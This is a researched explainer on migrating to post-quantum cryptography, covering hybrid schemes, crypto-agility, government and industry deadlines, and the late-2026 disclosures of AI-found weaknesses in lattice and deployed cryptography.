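The extra kilobyte or so in each direction for key exchange rarely matters. Signatures are harder to accommodate, because setting up a secure web connection typically involves about five signatures and two public keys. These take up 384 bytes with Ed25519 and about 14,700 with ML-DSA-44. Engineers are developing a more compact system for websites, in which one signature covers a large batch of certificates. Valsorda expects other systems to use the large signatures as they are.

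New code can also contain mistakes. In 2023 researchers found that several implementations of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, performed a division whose running time depended on secret data. An attacker who could measure that time precisely might recover the key. Valsorda, who specialises in this kind of software, still expects very few bugs, because he finds ML-KEM and ML-DSA much easier to implement safely than the older methods.

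The mathematics behind the new methods has also been tested less, which is why the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's urgency in December. The best-known example of the risk is SIKE, a post-quantum key exchange based on an idea from 2011. It was still a candidate for standardisation in July 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke it. Their program recovered a key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

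ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026, Anthropic shared the result whose title had leaked, a new quantum attack on the structured lattices that both standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, found the attack far from practical. The attack gains its advantage as one measure of the lattice's size grows, but the standards fix that measure at 256. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of either standard.

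The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends continuing the migration, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the old systems. Older cryptography isn't necessarily safe either, since the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December are in cryptography already in use, not in NIST's post-quantum standards.

Another objection is that attackers seldom need to break cryptography. Schneier (2026) has long argued that the mathematics is the strongest part of most security systems. His April 2026 newsletter reported that a set of hacking tools exploited 23 flaws in iPhone software, and that South Korea's tax service published a photograph of the recovery phrase for a seized cryptocurrency wallet. A thief used the phrase to take tokens worth about $4.8 million and apparently returned them, but a second thief then took them. Engineers who spend the next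 three years replacing signatures will have less time to prevent losses like these.

These arguments are stronger against hurrying than against starting. With P = 28%, completing a migration in three years instead of five lowers the chance of finishing too late from 8% to 3%. If the faster schedule raises the chance of an equally serious mistake by more than five percentage points, it does more harm than good. With P = 49%, the threshold is about ten points. Starting earlier reduces the risk of finishing too late without requiring faster work, and Mosca and Piani list rushed migrations among the dangers of starting late.

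### Hybrid schemes

A hybrid key exchange runs an old method and a new one together and mixes their results into one key. An attacker has to break both methods to find that key. The most common hybrid combines X25519 with ML-KEM-768. Keeping X25519, the old method, adds only 32 bytes in each direction, less than 3% of the total.

Suppose there is a 28% chance of a CRQC within ten years, and an independent 5% chance that someone learns to break ML-KEM with ordinary computers. Recorded messages would have a 28% chance of exposure with X25519 alone, 5% with ML-KEM alone, and 1.4% with both. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in 2019, they combined it with X25519, so the later break of SIKE didn't expose that traffic to ordinary computers.

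This protection disappears if the attack on ML-KEM needs a quantum computer, as the November attack does, because the same machine could break X25519. Protecting against such an attack would require a second post-quantum method based on different mathematics, and CIRG wants NIST to standardise more of these. X25519, the older half of the hybrid, may also be weaker than it seems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the December warning that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought.

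Valsorda had already rejected hybrids for most signatures. One draft standard lists 18 combinations of old and new keys, and he expects engineers to lose time working out how to handle them. Hybrids also have less benefit for signatures than for encryption. If someone breaks a signature method, an organisation can switch to another to prevent more forgeries, but it can't re-encrypt messages an attacker has already recorded.

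A satellite with a permanent key is an exception, because its owner can't switch. It would be worthwhile for the satellite to require two signatures based on different mathematics. Another choice is SLH-DSA, a standard whose security depends only on hash functions. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, but that hardly matters for a satellite that receives a few updates a year.

### Replacing it even if the machine is far off

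In March 2026 Schneier wrote that he wasn't worried about quantum computation because "the math is ahead of the physics". A week later he still didn't expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near 2029, but he called Google's plan to migrate by that year a good move because "crypto-agility is always a good thing". Crypto-agility means being able to change cryptographic methods without rebuilding the systems that use them.

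In 2024, Google advised organisations to list where they use cryptography, practise changing keys, and keep cryptographic code separate from the rest of their software. These steps would help after any serious break, whether by a quantum computer, a mathematician or an AI model.

Schneier's argument supports being able to switch algorithms more than meeting any particular deadline. An organisation could become agile and still be using RSA in 2035. This might be reasonable for signatures it can update, because agility shortens the migration time in Mosca's inequality and allows a later start. Agility doesn't justify waiting to replace key exchange, because no later change can protect messages an attacker has already recorded.

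## How have migration deadlines moved, and how far has migration got?

In 2022 the US government aimed to protect its systems against quantum attack by 2035. By December 2026 its deadline for the most important systems was 2030, Google's deadline was 2029, and Anthropic and OpenAI planned to finish migrating in the first half of 2027. Post-quantum key exchange already protects much of web traffic, but post-quantum signatures are still rare.

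### Eight years to choose the algorithms

Nobody could set a firm migration deadline before there were post-quantum algorithms to migrate to. In December 2016, a year after Mosca gave his odds of a break by 2026, NIST asked cryptographers to propose some. NIST reasoned that the existing public-key systems had taken almost 20 years to deploy, so work on their successors had to begin whether or not anyone could predict when a CRQC would arrive.

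Cryptographers then spent years trying to break each other's proposals. In August 2024 NIST published its first three post-quantum standards: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

According to Żarski and colleagues, NIST had still not completed the standard for FN-DSA, a third signature method, by the end of September 2026. It had chosen a second key-exchange method, HQC, in March 2025 but had not yet published a standard for it. Eight more signature methods were still competing in a separate process.

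### What each deadline rests on

| Set by | When | What should be done | Deadline | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | May 2022 | as much of the migration as is feasible | 2035 | precaution |
| NSA | September 2022 | new purchases for national security systems must be quantum-resistant | from 1 January 2027 | procurement |
| UK cybersecurity agency | March 2025 | highest-priority systems, then everything | 1 January 2031, then 2035 | precaution |
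| EU member states | June 2025 | high-risk systems, then as many others as feasible | end of 2030, then 2035 | precaution |
| Google and Cloudflare | 2026 | their own systems | 2029 | smaller estimates of the machine needed |
| White House | June 2026 | key exchange in the most important systems, then signatures, then everything | 2030, 2031 and 2035 | precaution |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | December 2026 | their own systems | first half of 2027 | weaknesses they had found |

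These dates are deadlines for migration, not forecasts that a CRQC will exist in that year. Google's comes closest to being based on such a forecast. According to *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (EFF Deeplinks, 2026), Google brought its date forward because of two new papers. Smaller resource estimates make an early CRQC more plausible, so a cautious company has reason to finish migrating sooner even if it thinks a CRQC is more likely to arrive later.

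Google's 2029 deadline could mean the start or the end of the year. In early April 2026, EFF counted 33 months until the deadline, which puts it at the beginning of January 2029. If Google meant the end of the year, it had 12 more months.

The NSA's rule for purchases has to take effect long before the 2035 migration deadline because equipment stays in use for years. If a radio or a router lasts eight years, everything an agency buys before 2027 will be out of service by 2035. An agency that keeps buying vulnerable equipment until 2030 will have to replace some of it early or miss the deadline. The rule's start date therefore depends on how long equipment lasts, and would make sense under a wide range of quantum computing forecasts.

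Reporters disagree about how the June 2026 executive order changed the deadlines. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that it moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. The table follows the more detailed account by Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. They report that high-value and high-impact systems must have post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, but that agencies have until 2035 to finish everything else. If they are right, the final deadline has not moved since 2022, and the government has added earlier deadlines for high-value and high-impact systems.

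The UK and the EU also set an earlier deadline for priority systems and a later one for the rest. The EU's first deadline is the end of 2030, and the UK's is a day later, on 1 January 2031. The UK wants organisations to have found their vulnerable systems and made a plan by 2028, and the EU asked its members to start by the end of 2026.

### How far migration has got

Key exchange is well ahead. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the traffic it received from people, not bots, used post-quantum key exchange. That figure covers the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. The connection from Cloudflare to a website's own server may still use the old methods.

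By December 2026, most web servers and browsers, including Chrome and Safari, supported ML-KEM, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). So did OpenSSH and the messaging services Signal and iMessage. A connection can use ML-KEM only if the software at both ends supports it, so support at one end does not guarantee use.

Migration to post-quantum signatures has barely started. Ryan found that programming libraries were beginning to support ML-DSA and FN-DSA, and that some organisations had started signing software and certificates with ML-DSA, but that few protocols used either method.

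Key exchange moved first because it was easier to migrate and more urgent. Attackers can already record messages to decrypt later. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can migrate key exchange now with little overhead, but that identity checks and communication over slow radio links remain hard to migrate.

A few companies also control enough software to change key exchange for millions of people at once. When a browser maker adds ML-KEM in an update, its users get the protection on every site that supports it, usually without noticing. Changing signatures involves many more organisations, and they have to act in order. Certificate authorities, which vouch for websites and software publishers, must first create new keys. Makers of browsers and operating systems must then decide to trust those keys before the authorities can issue new certificates. Website owners can't drop their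 old certificates until nearly all their visitors' browsers can check the new ones.

Suppliers can also delay the migration of key exchange. EFF noted in April 2026 that anyone running the web server NGINX on Ubuntu, a common combination, had only just received the settings needed for the upgrade.

US government agencies face an additional delay because they generally need cryptographic software that has passed an official test called FIPS 140-3. Only 16 implementations of post-quantum cryptography had passed as of September 2026, according to *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), by an analyst at the R Street Institute, a US think tank. That number measures what agencies can buy, and one widely used product could serve many of them. But agencies have few suppliers to choose from three years before their first big deadline.

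Agencies should at least know by now what they have to replace, because they have had to send the White House inventories of their vulnerable cryptography since 2023. In 2024 the White House used these inventories to estimate that migrating everything except national security systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. Yet in December 2026 the NSA was still telling operators of classified and military systems to begin with an inventory. The R Street analyst said any agency that needed this advice had put off basic modernisation and ignored earlier orders.

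Spending forecasts are weak evidence of how much migration work companies have done. Żarski and colleagues compared several market reports, whose predictions ranged from $2.8 billion by 2030 to $20.5 billion by 2033. The reports counted different things, and some included other kinds of quantum cryptography.

### Two disclosures in one week

Two unrelated discoveries became public between 30 November and 5 December 2026, and many people confused them. One weakens the mathematics behind the new algorithms, while the other concerns older cryptography that is already in use.

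| | Anthropic's lattice papers | The withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Made public | 30 November, with the methods | 2 and 5 December, without the methods |
| Cryptography concerned | the type of lattice behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | some deployed cryptography, unnamed |
| NIST's post-quantum standards | weaker in theory, not broken | unaffected |
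| Needs a quantum computer | yes | not stated |
| Threat today | none in practice | no immediate threat to the public |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with a regular algebraic structure, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. Cryptographers had assumed that this structure gave attackers no significant help. The most practical attacks ignore it, Ryan explains, but Anthropic's algorithm exploits it.

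The number of steps grows roughly as n^(c log n), where n measures the size of the repeating structure and c is a constant. This quasi-polynomial growth is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had hoped for.

We can't infer much about any particular key from the formula, because the result depends heavily on c. In ML-KEM, n is 256, so log n (base 2) is 8 and the attack would take about 256^(8c), or 2^(64c), steps. That would be an alarming 2^64 steps if c were 1, but an infeasible 2^1024 if c were 16. CIRG found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack, so ML-KEM is nowhere near the alarming case.

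*Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Aaronson's observation that the number of steps in the attack also grows exponentially with a power of the lattice's rank, the number of structured blocks it combines. The stronger versions of ML-KEM keep n at 256 and raise the rank from 2 to 3 or 4, which increases the number of steps the attack needs. Aaronson thinks the danger to this kind of encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can make the attack scale better with rank.

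Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the two standards. It found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. Ryan advised organisations already using ML-KEM or ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys or methods makes them more likely to expose data by mistake. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had told organisations to keep to its existing timelines.

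**The withheld weaknesses**

On 2 December the NSA (2026) told operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

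Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026).

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin noticed two signs that they did not. The NSA wrote of "companies" in the plural, and it still directed operators to the lattice-based standards. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to weaknesses each had found while testing unreleased models, and said these were unrelated to the lattice papers.

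The two companies said they saw no immediate threat but were hurrying because AI is advancing quickly and laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research, so others could find the same weaknesses. They had planned to finish their own migrations several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier.

### What outsiders can infer

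The agencies and companies have not said which algorithms are affected, but Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other accounts. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a common 256-bit elliptic curve, was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and called the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

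Schneier's report is less dramatic than it sounds, because cryptographers call a system broken once an attack takes fewer steps than the system was designed to require, even if nobody could carry the attack out. Finding a P-256 key on an ordinary computer should take about 2^128 steps. A method that took 2^100 steps would count as a break but would still be far too slow to use.

Valsorda had already inferred that 256-bit curves were vulnerable, and he then concluded that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He reasoned that a better quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without major progress towards a machine to run it, and nobody had mentioned any such progress.

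One piece of the NSA's advice fits his reading. Matishak and Martin report that the agency suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. This would do little against a quantum computer, because breaking RSA-3072 by Gidney's method takes 2,043 logical qubits, only 46% more than the 1,399 for RSA-2048. A larger key makes more sense as protection against an attack by ordinary computers.

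It is weak evidence, though, because the NSA may just have been repeating its existing rules. It told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, none of which it currently approves for national security systems. It also did not say that the methods had been broken.

### Official advice after the disclosures

Few official deadlines have changed so far, despite the new urgency. On 2 December, the NCSC called for urgent action, but in line with its existing timelines. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) confirms that the deadline for the highest-priority work is still 1 January 2031. Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, aimed the warning at organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology, and advised most others to take "a measured approach". The agency's chief technical officer confirmed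 the next day that an undisclosed discovery existed.

In the United States, NIST will probably be the next to bring its deadlines forward. Under its draft plan of November 2024, it would discourage RSA-2048 after 2030 and forbid RSA and elliptic curves after 2035. On 3 December, according to Soghoian, NIST told organisations to speed up their migrations and promised a more aggressive timetable soon. It also said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, which appears to mean the lattice papers. NIST did not discuss the withheld weaknesses.

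Following the NSA's advice will also take longer than "immediately" suggests. Operators can change some settings at once, such as turning off weak options for web connections. But they must set up new certificate authorities before they can issue new certificates, and they may have to replace old equipment. The R Street analyst expects the work to take months to years, and warns that trying to finish immediately, rather than start immediately, will almost certainly cause outages. Soghoian fears a repeat of the upgrade for the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing.

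### Why the disclosures don't bring a quantum computer nearer

Neither disclosure reports any progress in building a quantum computer. The lattice algorithm would need a machine far larger than a CRQC, so it has no effect on when a CRQC will arrive.

The withheld weaknesses could affect a forecast only if they included a better quantum attack on RSA or elliptic curves, which would reduce the size of the machine needed. Neither the companies nor the agencies have said that the weaknesses include one. If the attacks run on ordinary computers, as Valsorda believes, a CRQC may matter less, because an attacker might not need one.

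An organisation can therefore have good reason to migrate sooner even if its forecast for quantum computing hasn't changed. Suppose it puts the chance of a CRQC within ten years at 28%, the low reading of the latest expert survey, and now also sees an independent 10% chance that someone will develop a practical attack on its old cryptography using ordinary computers. The chance of at least one of these happening is 1 − 0.72 × 0.90, or about 35%, which is seven percentage points higher than the chance of a CRQC alone.

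As a result, future deadlines will be harder to interpret. Until late 2026, when a company brought its deadline forward, one could reasonably suspect that it expected a quantum computer sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI's 2027 deadline doesn't imply this, and the same may be true of any deadline that NIST or another agency sets in response to the withheld weaknesses.

### Preparing to replace algorithms more than once

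By early December 2026, organisations had reasons to worry about both the algorithms they were replacing and the replacements. A week earlier, they could still think of migration as a single move from weak algorithms to strong ones. This strengthens the case for crypto-agility, the ability to switch algorithms easily, because an organisation that has it doesn't have to predict which algorithms will fail.

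In an agile system, programs use a shared component to sign or encrypt data, and the algorithm is a setting in that component. Engineers can change the setting in one place instead of finding and rewriting every program that uses RSA.

The NSA advises buyers to ensure that systems have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. A device built for elliptic-curve signatures may not have room for ML-DSA's much larger signatures, however well its software is written. The agency prioritizes the signatures that protect firmware, the basic software built into a device, because they are among the hardest to replace.

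Agility also means being able to turn old algorithms off. When two computers connect, they usually agree on an algorithm that both support. If they still accept a broken one, an attacker who interferes with the connection may be able to make them use it. A system that adds ML-KEM but keeps every older option can therefore remain open to attack.

HAWK, a lattice-based signature method, shows how quickly a promising algorithm can fail. It had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation and was one of nine candidates in the third. On 28 July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Anthropic's researchers had used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

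Żarski and colleagues explain that the attack on HAWK roughly halved the "block size" an attacker needs. The number of steps grows exponentially with block size, so halving the block size reduces that number to about its square root. A method meant to withstand 2^128 steps would withstand only about 2^64. No real system was using HAWK, so nobody had to replace it urgently.

The cryptographer Matthew Green argued soon afterwards that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Engineers are already replacing old algorithms, and a weakness that AI finds in a new one now will do less damage than one found after everyone has adopted it. He made an exception for the possibility that AI will solve all the hard mathematical problems that public-key cryptography depends on.

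Agility is useful only if there is another algorithm to switch to. For signatures, organisations can switch to SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions instead of lattices. For key exchange, ML-KEM was still NIST's only finished post-quantum standard at the end of September 2026. NIST is also standardising HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, so an attack on lattices should not affect it. Until that standard is finished, an agile organisation will have no approved replacement if ML-KEM fails.

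In its advice, the NCSC treats cryptographic agility as part of migration. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, recommended agility in response to the lattice papers, according to the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026). Agility takes the least work to add during the current migration, while engineers are already finding and changing every use of the old algorithms. An organisation that replaces RSA with ML-DSA but makes ML-DSA just as hard to replace would have to do most of that work again if someone broke ML-DSA.
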